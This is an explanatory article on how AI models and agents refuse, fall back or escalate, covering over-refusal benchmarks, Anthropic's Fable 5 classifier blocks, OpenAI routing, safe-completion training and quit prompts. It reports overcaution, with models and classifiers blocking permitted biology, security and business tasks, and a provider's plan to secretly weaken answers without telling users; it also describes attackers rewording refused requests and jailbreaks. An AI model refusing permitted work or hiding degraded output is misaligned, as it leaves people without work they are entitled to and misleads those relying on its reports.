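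Real errors are not independent, because a classifier tends to react to the subject, and a task usually keeps to one subject. If 1% of tasks concern a sensitive subject on which each call has a 10% chance of a false stop, and the other 99% never set off the classifier, the average is still 0.1% per call. But nearly all the sensitive tasks are interrupted and no others, so about 1% of tasks are interrupted instead of the 18% given by the formula that assumes independence. In general, that formula overstates how many tasks are interrupted when some tasks have riskier-looking calls than others.

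If errors are independent, every customer loses some tasks but can usually finish them by trying again. If errors are strongly correlated, the average customer is better off, but a few lose nearly everything and retrying doesn't help them. The exam-question test showed the correlated pattern. Fable 5's safeguards blocked some harmless questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes. They blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 9 of 15 in college chemistry and 8 of 15 in college medicine, but none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics.

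The block rates that matter for agents are hard to measure. The same test's result of zero blocks in 45 questions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and even a 1% rate would interrupt most 200-call tasks. To establish with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless requests with no blocks. Over-refusal tests with a few hundred prompts can identify a badly tuned model, but they are too small to show that a model is reliable enough for long tasks.

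How much work one block stops also depends on how the agent is built. According to the test's write-up, when one agent delegates work to others, an error in a single helper can halt the whole session. A large agent system could then lose hours of finished work if one helper is blocked after reading a paragraph about enzymes.

### Agents that refuse permitted work

The wording of a request is often not enough to determine whether a tool-using agent should refuse it. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant that summarises an internal sales report. The user then asks for individual customer records, says a manager has approved it, and wants the file sent outside the company. Whether the agent should comply depends on the company's policy and on whether the approval exists and is still valid.

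The benchmark simulates such conversations. A language model plays either an honest user or an attacker, and the agent under test uses tools in a simulated environment that records every action. The attacker adapts to the agent's replies, rephrasing requests that are refused and falsely claiming approval when the agent demands authorisation. The benchmark has 35 scenarios in seven fields, such as finance and software operations, and 22 types of attack. These produced more than 2,500 conversations, averaging 14.7 turns.

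Each conversation gets one of five outcomes. If the policy permits the action, the agent either completes it safely or over-refuses. If the policy forbids it, the agent either refuses correctly or completes something unsafe. The fifth outcome, indeterminate, covers broken tools and other technical failures, so that crashes aren't counted as refusals. The outcome depends on both what the agent did and what it wrote. Automated checks compare the recorded actions with the policy, language models judge cases the checks can't settle, and people review the uncertain ones.

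Asif and colleagues tested 13 models. These are six of the results, in percent except for the last column:

| Model | Unsafe completion | Over-refusal | Permitted tasks completed | Calibration score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 7 | 94 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 10 | 97 | 95.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 17 | 72 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 16 | 84 | 80.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 30 | 69 | 63.8 |
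| Mistral Large 3 | 58 | 33 | 61 | 50.6 |

The columns have different denominators. Llama's completions and over-refusals add up to 107%, which could not happen if both were shares of the same conversations.

The published calibration scores match the geometric mean of the percentage of cases without an unsafe completion and the percentage of permitted tasks completed. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that is √(98 × 94) = 96.0. The geometric mean is a sensible choice because an agent that does nothing scores 0. A plain average would give that agent 50, almost as much as Mistral Large 3, which does some of the work but does it badly.

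Across these models, more refusal did not generally go with more safety. Mistral Large 3 had the highest rates of both over-refusal and unsafe completions among the 13, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rates of both. This differs from the pattern in *OR-Bench*, probably because the 13 models vary greatly in ability, and a weak model misjudges both permitted and forbidden actions. A developer who adjusts a single model still faces a trade-off between the two mistakes, but comparing strong models with weak ones can hide it. The exception is Claude Opus 4.6, which had the second-lowest rate of unsafe completions but over-refused more than GPT-4o. That looks like the result of where its refusal threshold was set.

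The benchmark also includes "safe twins", permitted requests that closely resemble the attacks. Llama-3.3-70B completed 98% of these and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 74%. Despite this resemblance, every model refused the twins slightly less often than other permitted requests. The difference is exactly one percentage point for all 13 models. Separate noisy measurements would not normally be this regular, so the twin figures deserve some caution. Asif and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested.

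Longer conversations also produced more missed stops. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe completions was 5% when the conversation lasted one turn and 22% at full length. A developer who sees only the second figure may want to make the agent more suspicious at every step, but even a low rate of false refusals per turn adds up over a long task. If GPT-5.6 Sol's 7% over-refusal were spread evenly and independently over 14.7 turns, it would be about 0.5% per turn, and a 200-turn task would have a 63% chance of being interrupted. The rate in ordinary work is probably much lower, since *BLINDSPOT* concentrates on situations where policy matters.

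### Training an agent when to refuse

Agents can learn to refuse fewer harmless requests. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method called MOSAIC, in which the agent plans a step, may write out a safety check, and then acts or refuses. To refuse, the agent calls a refusal tool with a written justification, which ends the task. The agent also learns when to skip the check, so that routine steps stay quick.

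To produce the training signal, the agent tries each task four times, and a second language model compares every pair of complete attempts and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt earns one point for each comparison it wins and half a point for each tie, for a maximum of three. The reward also favours correct formatting and discourages long-windedness. Agarwal and colleagues chose comparisons over absolute scores because when the agent refuses matters. An agent that refuses a planted instruction at once and one that follows it halfway before backing out may both end with a refusal, and they can easily receive the same absolute score.

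The researchers trained three small open models and tested them on AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs malicious tasks with harmless versions. They also gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same plan-and-check structure without the training.

| Model | Harm score on malicious tasks, before → after | Refusal of harmless tasks, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 13% → 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 13% → 23% |
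| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 43% → 19% |
| GPT-4o (structure only) | 0.31 → 0.07 | 0% → 19% |
| GPT-5 (structure only) | 0.11 → 0.06 | 0% → 24% |

Qwen2.5 improved overall, because its harm score halved while false refusals rose by only two points. Phi-4 seems to have traded some safety for fewer false refusals. It refused 43% of harmless tasks before training and far fewer afterward, but its harm score rose and planted instructions succeeded against it more often. For GPT-4o and GPT-5, the added structure caused false refusals where there had been none. Developers who add such a check to a model they already trust might therefore make it more cautious than they want.

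Another approach is to reward helpful safe answers more than bare refusals. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, found that agents with a search engine gave harmful answers up to twice as often as the same models without one, and up to three times as often after training that rewarded only correct answers. Their training method penalises unsafe answers and unsafe search queries, and scores safe answers from 1 to 4 for helpfulness, so a flat refusal receives little reward. It reduced a small model's harmful output by over 90%, and the model answered ordinary questions about as well as one trained only for accuracy.

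### Claude Fable 5's biology block

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. The company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries, including harmless ones. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests. Software that called the API got a refusal unless its developer had set up a fallback.

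Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Others found very different rates, several of which appear in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

| Who measured | How often the safeguards stepped in |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Under 5% of sessions |
| Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models | About 8% of tasks in its general index |
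| The evaluators of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks | About 35% of tasks |
| *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* | 36% of harmless exam questions |
| Vals AI, another testing company | Nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions |

These figures can all be true because each comes from a different mix of subjects. An average over all sessions is almost no help in predicting how often a model will refuse a biologist's requests. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.1% to 74.9%, but its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%, and its rank on that set fell from 2nd to 94th.

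#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the fullest defence of the broad block. The company's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities unavailable elsewhere. Safe and dangerous biology are also hard to separate. Scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom toxins. People with bad intentions can present their work as such research. Anthropic expected many false positives but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

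Anthropic also blocks some requests that it considers probably harmless, and calls these the *safety margin*. It argues that the margin helps against jailbreaks, because a narrow trick that gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only harmless material. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The argument is right that the threshold should be very low if M is catastrophic and F is an answer from a slightly weaker model. But a low threshold doesn't explain why the classifier blocked every question in high-school biology and only 11 of 15 in virology. A good classifier with a cautious setting would block the virology questions first. The samples are small, but the classifier of June 2026 seems to have reacted more to biology as a subject than to danger. Anthropic would presumably reply that it had no better classifier yet and that a crude one let programmers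 and accountants start using the model, and the tradeoff was a good one for those users.

#### The critics' case

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, also complained, telling CSO that Fable 5 passed his routine work on incident response and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. This work is defensive, so his experience suggests that the classifier was reacting to security in general. But the exam-question test recorded no blocks on 15 questions about computer security. The classifier may have reacted to practical tasks and ignored textbook knowledge, though this would not explain the near-total refusals that Vals AI found.

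Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' harmless sessions stopped partway through a task. Some customers looked for alternatives. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

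A more serious complaint was about restrictions that users could not see. Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Fable 5 that the system would identify requests aimed at developing advanced language models and limit its effectiveness on them without telling the user. Customers cannot count these hidden refusals or even distinguish them from poor performance. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the interventions visible. Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, welcomed the change but wanted the company to stop restricting such requests altogether.

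#### The retraining and the later models

Before Fable 5 returned in July following the government's export controls, Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier to block the jailbreak that had prompted the order. It did so in over 99% of cases, but at first it also interrupted customers more often by flagging harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If other models could find the same flaws anyway, as Anthropic maintained, the classifier probably added little safety, and its main benefit may have been allowing the model to return.

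In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier. The company rewrote the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and outside experts to comment. It then produced new training data from the rules and checked that the retrained classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

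The improvement varied widely around that average. The gains went mainly to people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork, and to doctors and nurses with clinical questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. A product for patients could therefore lose almost all its false stops, while one for drug developers might hardly change. Interruptions to long tasks also fall by less than the per-call rate. If a product's false-stop rate fell by 85%, from 1% to 0.15% per call, the share of 200-call tasks interrupted would fall from 87% to 26%, again assuming independence.

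Fable 5.1 followed in September. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promised users of Claude Code, its programming agent, about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a rule change. Fable 5.1 may search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do, so some blocks that were correct under the old rule were no longer required. Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of the less capable Opus 5.

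The interventions also affected Anthropic's own benchmark results. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5 scored zero on every task where the safeguards were triggered. It scored 17.1% overall, compared with 26.9% for Opus 5 and 31.4% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks were affected, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to the safeguards.

Fable 5.2 came out in November and had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If the successive cuts are compounded, about 9% of the original biology blocks and 16% of the original cybersecurity blocks would remain. These two estimates are rough because Anthropic measured the cuts on different products and against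 different starting points.

Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as those in Fable 5.1. If so, the company has built better classifiers and not just raised the threshold for blocking. The published figures can't settle this because they count only blocks, which would fall whether the classifier had become more precise or more lenient. An outsider would also need to know how often the classifier failed to block requests it should have blocked, before and after each change. Two outside organisations tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic reported no sign of a critical jailbreak, which is some indirect evidence for its claim.

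Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research, along with security work such as penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its own systems. Researchers who need these abilities can apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's verification programmes. Their access depends on who they are as well as what they ask, which gives Anthropic better evidence about p than the text of a request alone.

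## Passing a refused request to another model, or answering in part

When a model refuses a request, the service can still give the customer something. A *fallback* passes the request to another model, a simpler program or a person. The model can also answer only the safe part of the request. Either way, the service runs in a *degraded mode*, a defined state with fewer abilities or permissions than normal. The customer may not know that they got less than they asked for.

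### How Anthropic's fallback works

In Anthropic's own apps, the switch to another model is automatic. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* gives the rules for Claude Opus 5.5:

| What the classifier flags | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing exploits | Opus 4.8 takes over |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology and toxicology | Opus 5 takes over |
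| A few tasks in developing the most advanced language models | Opus 5 takes over |
| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | The request is blocked |

The user sees a notice, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. Users who don't want the weaker model can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't type can cause a switch.

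For software that calls the API, where developers have to ask for a fallback, Anthropic can handle the retry on its own servers, in what it calls *server-side fallback*:

1. The developer adds a fallback setting to the request. The value "default" lets Anthropic choose the second model according to the policy area. A developer who wants more control can name up to three models, which the API tries in order.
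2. A classifier declines the request.
3. The API runs the same request on the fallback model within the same call, so the developer's software receives one response.
4. The response names the model that answered, marks the point where the switch happened and lists every attempt.
5. For about an hour, the API sends later turns of the conversation straight to the fallback model. The refused text is still in the conversation, so the first model would probably refuse again.

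Server-side fallback works only on some platforms. Elsewhere, developers can use *client-side fallback*, in which their own software detects the refusal and sends the request to another model. Developers can use code that Anthropic supplies for this or write their own.

How much the customer loses depends on the task. In the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scored 1,932 and Opus 4.8 scored 1,890 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work. On the Diamond set of FrontierCode, a programming test, Fable 5 scored 29.3 and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4. A shop that issues refunds would probably see no difference, but a team with a hard programming problem might.

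Because a conversation stays on the fallback model, a few refusals can affect many calls. Suppose each call in a 200-call task has an independent 0.1% chance of a false stop. If the fallback never refuses, every task can continue, but the weaker model handles about 9% of all calls, assuming each task finishes within the hour.

### Where the fallback fails

Only a classifier's decision triggers the fallback. If the first model is overloaded or the customer has reached its rate limit, the API returns an error, which the developer has to handle. Naming a second model therefore doesn't protect the customer from an outage of the first, though the customer could easily think it does.

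Some refusals have no recommended fallback, including refusals of requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning. So the default setting would not help the refund shop if a "reasoning" field in its form kept triggering the classifier. Anthropic advises changing the prompt in such cases.

The fallback model also needs spare capacity. If it is overloaded or over its rate limit, the refusal stands, and the response includes a suggested model to try directly. Anthropic tells developers to set the fallback model's limits according to the refusals they expect. A refund agent that gets 10,000 requests a day and has 1% of them refused would need capacity for about 100 fallback requests a day. That would be far too little if a faulty classifier started flagging every request.

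The fallback setting applies to a single request, so model calls that a tool makes do not inherit it. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that retry buttons and similar features often build their own requests, any of which can omit the setting. Large agents also often delegate parts of a task to *subagents*. Only the agent that receives the refusal switches models, so one session can combine work from a strong model and a weaker one.

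A refusal partway through an answer can also leave a broken tool call, for example when a classifier intervenes while the refund agent is writing a payment instruction. The fragment is unusable, and Anthropic tells developers to drop it before the next turn, along with any other calls to their own tools that came before the switch to the fallback model. If the shop's software has already run an earlier payment call, the fallback model will have no record of it and may issue the payment again. The shop can prevent this by waiting for the whole answer before it runs any tool.

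When the fallback model takes over a long task, it gets the conversation so far but usually can't read the first model's private reasoning either.

#### Counting refusals and fallback answers

A working fallback makes refusals easy to overlook, because the customer still gets an answer. Anthropic recommends recording one event for each refusal and another for each answer from a fallback model, then setting an alarm on the gap between the two counts. If the refund agent has 100 refusals and 98 fallback answers in a day, two requests went unanswered. If there are only 40 fallback answers, something is broken, perhaps a new feature without the fallback setting or an exhausted rate limit. The refusal count alone also shows how often the first model failed to do the job.

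To get a meaningful gap between refusals and fallback answers, the shop should count a fallback answer only if it followed a refusal in the same turn and was not itself a refusal. After a switch, later turns go to the fallback model without a new refusal, so one refusal followed by nine such turns produces ten fallback answers. The extra nine could hide nine unanswered refusals elsewhere. The API also records a fallback attempt when the fallback model itself refuses.

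### OpenAI's routing and verified access

OpenAI also sends some risky requests to weaker models, but it relies more on tracking the account that sends them. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in early 2026, describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a second model judges how dangerous it is. OpenAI routes some of the high-risk traffic to a less capable model and records each account's behaviour. Users who often do high-risk security work have to verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme to keep the model's full abilities.

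OpenAI set the monitor to catch as much as possible, accepting more false alarms. On a deliberately difficult test set, only 37% of the user prompts that the second stage flagged belonged in the high-risk or harmful categories. The share could be quite different in ordinary use, but some developers doing routine work were bound to be switched to the weaker model.

At first, OpenAI did not always tell users when it rerouted their requests. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a paying user describes how GPT-5.3-Codex became slower and felt different one afternoon. The user's logs showed that GPT-5.2 was answering. OpenAI said it planned to add notices about rerouting, in a statement quoted in the developer forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), the product had such a notice by April, and repeated flags could lead OpenAI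 to reroute all of a user's requests until the user obtained trusted access or the restriction expired.

The rules for the API may be harsher. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers models that the company classes as High or Critical for cybersecurity. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI can suspend access to the model, and requests then return an error. The page mentions a seven-day period, which customers can appeal to shorten. If a customer attaches an identifier for each end user, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned. Otherwise the suspension can cover the whole organisation, so if a security company serves 500 clients through one account, suspicious activity by one client could cut off the model for all of them.

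When Anthropic's classifiers refuse a request, the customer loses one answer or spends an hour on a weaker model. A suspension by OpenAI can be far more disruptive. It at least shows up in ordinary error monitoring, but the cause can still be hard to work out. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer of business software complains that OpenAI sent a warning without identifying the prompt that caused it or saying what to avoid in future.

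OpenAI also has a milder option, which is to delay a response while it runs an extra check. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that the response then either continues or is withheld. An earlier version of the page said that users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, could retry with a faster but possibly less capable model. This let users choose between speed and quality, a choice most fallback systems don't offer.

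### Training a model to answer in part

Routing leaves the refusal in place and passes the request to another model. OpenAI has also tried to reduce the need for refusals through training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method it used for GPT-5.

The older method, refusal training, taught a model to judge the user's intent and then either comply or refuse. This made it sensitive to wording. In one example, a user asked OpenAI's earlier model o3 for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model gave full details when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a request for the same information began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen".

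Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between three responses: a full answer, a limited answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal with a reason and some alternatives. It then practises on safety-related prompts and receives a reward for each response:

r = h × s

Here s is a safety score and h is a helpfulness score, both from 0 to 1. A response can earn a high helpfulness score by doing the task or by offering useful alternatives. Suppose a dangerous answer scores h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal scores h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a general explanation scores h = 0.6 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the explanation. A reward that only checks whether the model refused correctly would give it no reason to add the explanation.

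OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The test is now whether the answer would make harm materially easier, rather than whether the user wants advice on wrongdoing. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not instructions. It should still refuse if the user states an intention to cause harm.

#### The results against refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Human reviewers judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy:

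| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than its rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Smaller model, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The first two rows are the fairest test of the method, and they show a clear gain in helpfulness with no loss of safety. Automated grading on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT gave similar results overall. Safe-completion training also made the remaining mistakes less serious. On prompts related to biological weapons, 43% of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 15% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

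It is less clear how much the method helps people whose requests were harmless. In the controlled comparison, the automated helpfulness score, which runs from 1 to 4, rose by more than one point on malicious prompts but only slightly on harmless and dual-use ones. The scale explains part of the difference. A bare refusal scores 1 and a response with safety advice scores 2, so a model can gain a point on a malicious prompt by adding safety advice to a refusal. The results on biology prompts, some of which were harmless, are more encouraging, with a gain of about half a point at the same level of safety.

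Later models still use the method for some requests. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help fully with low-risk security questions, to give limited answers to high-risk dual-use ones, and to refuse or de-escalate requests for harmful actions. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does not change which requests a model refuses, but steers it towards explaining its refusals and offering constructive alternatives.

For an agent, a partial answer can be worse than a refusal. A person reading the answer can see that the model left something out, but a program receives an ordinary response and may treat it as complete. If a security tool requests a list of vulnerabilities and the model returns general advice on securing servers, the tool might record that there are no vulnerabilities. Many actions, such as sending a payment, also can't be split into a safe part and an unsafe part.

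### Weakening answers in secret

A good safe completion makes clear what it omits, but Anthropic's hidden safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop advanced language models did not. According to the system card's original description, preserved in Willison (2026), Anthropic would weaken Fable 5 itself rather than switch to another model. The card listed three possible techniques: changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and fine-tuning a small part of the model.

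Anthropic expected the weakened answers to make up about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share could be much higher within those organisations. If they sent an average amount of traffic and received all the weakened answers, at least 30% of their requests would be affected. Organisations that build language models probably send far more than average, and at ten times the average the share would be at least 3%.

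*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that by the day after the launch, Anthropic had announced that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that API customers would receive a reason for the refusal.

#### The case for secrecy

In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An attacker who sees each block can reword the request until one gets through. Anthropic argued that an invisible safeguard can be narrower, and that this let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. Consistent with that tradeoff, the company told Fortune that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

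But the secrecy was only partial, because the system card disclosed the safeguard's existence and the subjects it covered. A rival laboratory could read this and compare Fable 5's answers with another model's. Ordinary developers who had not read the card's 319 pages were the most likely to be misled.

#### The case against it

Some of the critics objected to the restriction itself, so making the safeguard visible does not answer their objections. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would use its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

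Others objected mainly to the secrecy. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from developing advanced models with Fable 5, but calls the hidden version a serious mistake. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion".

For an operator, meaning a company that runs an agent on the model, the secrecy is the bigger problem. A visible refusal can trigger a fallback, an alert or a call to staff, but an agent that receives a secretly weakened answer carries on with it without triggering any of these. If the answer is a flawed design for a training system, the company may use weeks of computing time before it discovers the flaw, and will probably blame its own engineers.

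Hidden weakening also casts doubt on the answers that are fine. Suppose 3 answers in 10,000 are weakened, and an engineer needs five minutes to check an answer. If the three are labeled, checking them takes 15 minutes. Without labels, the engineer has to check all 10,000, which takes more than 800 hours.

Such safeguards can also do more damage than their designers intend. Anthropic reports in its system card that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in the model. It reports no increase in signs of distress in the released version, which it expected to have little effect beyond its target. Operators could not have checked this because they could not tell when the safeguard was active.

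OpenAI did not notify the Codex user of the switch to GPT-5.2, but the response still included the name of the model that wrote it, so the user could discover the switch in the logs the same day. Anthropic's original design would have left users worse off, because Fable 5 itself would have written the weakened answers and users could not have detected the change from a log of model names.

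## When an agent should quit or ask a human

Switching to another model does not help when the information needed to decide a case is missing. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on "the broken lamp", and the order contains two lamps at different prices. No model can tell from the order which one broke. The agent can guess, quit the task, or escalate the case to a member of staff. Quitting leaves the request unresolved and escalating takes up staff time, so the agent needs a rule for when to do either.

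### The escalation threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule from two costs. Escalating costs c_l in staff time, whether or not the agent would have been right. Acting wrongly costs c_w, and acting correctly costs nothing. If the agent has probability p of being right, acting costs (1 − p)c_w on average. Escalating is therefore cheaper when c_l < (1 − p)c_w, which is the same as

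p < 1 − c_l / c_w.

If a review costs the refund shop $5 and a wrong refund costs it $100, the agent should ask a human when it is less than 95% sure that the refund is right. At 97% sure, it should pay, because the expected loss is $3, less than the cost of a review. At 90% sure, it should ask, because the expected loss is $10. The cut-off is therefore a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong, close to the 1 in 21 in the shop's rule for blocking suspicious requests. The two differ slightly because a block costs $5 only if the request was honest, while a review always costs $5.

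The threshold also depends on the size of the refund. If a wrong refund costs the shop the full amount, the threshold is 75% for a $20 refund and 99.5% for a $1,000 one. For a $4 refund the agent should never ask, since the review costs more than the worst possible mistake.

The rule works only if the agent's estimate of p is accurate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that expected cost rises as the estimate becomes more biased in either direction. If the refund agent overestimates p by 10 points, it will act whenever the true p is above 85%. At 85%, a payment has an expected loss of $15, three times the cost of asking.

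#### The thresholds that models use

The researchers tested when eight models escalate by giving them decisions with known answers, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or whether a lender approved a loan. Each prompt contained a hint and its accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers used many such cases to estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. The last column below applies the rule in reverse to show how serious an error would have to be to justify that threshold.

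| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, in reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | No finite cost |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No finite cost |

A threshold over 100% means that the line fitted to the model's choices stays above 50% escalation even at perfect accuracy.

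The prompts did not mention the consequences of a mistake, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But they vary widely, even between models from the same company. A shop that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get a much bolder agent without changing its instructions. A fallback to another model can also change the threshold in the middle of a task.

Most of the models also seemed to overestimate their own accuracy. The researchers removed the hints and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The inferred estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% and a true accuracy of 78%, but its errors on particular case types ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. The measure is indirect, since a model might escalate for reasons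 other than doubt.

#### Teaching a model the rule

The researchers then tried to improve two models' decisions. They treated one error as being as bad as four reviews, so a model should act only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. They counted how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
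| Prompt gives the cost of an error | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning before answering | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked better still. After training on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint and calculating the expected cost, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly almost every time, even on a type of decision it had not trained on. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and at the same cost ratio of four it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

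The training taught the model arithmetic that a few lines of ordinary code could do. Knowing p is harder. The refund shop could estimate it by having staff check a sample of the agent's past decisions and record how often the agent was right on each type of request.

### What quitting costs

A simpler approach is to tell the agent when to quit and let it judge the probabilities itself. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* tests this with 12 models on 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a test framework in which a language model simulates the tools. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

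The researchers compared an ordinary prompt with two others. One merely mentioned that the agent could quit. The other said that it must quit in certain situations, such as when it needed more information to act safely. A second model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. These are some of the results for the stricter prompt:

| Model | Quit rate | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
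| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| Average of all 12 | 25% | +0.40 | −0.03 |

Merely mentioning the option raised safety by only 0.17 on average, so most agents needed to be told when to use it.

The average helpfulness loss of 0.03 understates the loss for models that do quit, because it includes several open models that hardly ever do. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. Helpfulness also had little room to fall, since most of the models scored around 1 before the change, which on this scale means only a small chance that the agent had done what the user wanted. The scoring instructions also favour an agent that explains clearly why it cannot continue and asks a specific question. An agent that quits and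 asks which Bitcoin address to use can therefore keep much of its score, though in practice it has escalated to a human.

The bigger limitation is the choice of scenarios. Every instruction in ToolEmu leaves out something important, and the simulator steers events towards failure. The researchers did not run the prompts on ordinary, clear tasks, so the study does not measure how often the stricter prompt would cause false stops. Under that prompt, the agent should quit if it "cannot rule out negative consequences" for any of its possible next actions. An agent can never quite rule out that a refund claim is false. The prompt also tells it to gather more information first where it can do so safely, but a cautious model might still quit many good requests. If the refund agent quit 3% of them, 300 customers a day would go without an answer, and some of those tasks might not be safe to leave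 half done.

### Agents that miss the gap

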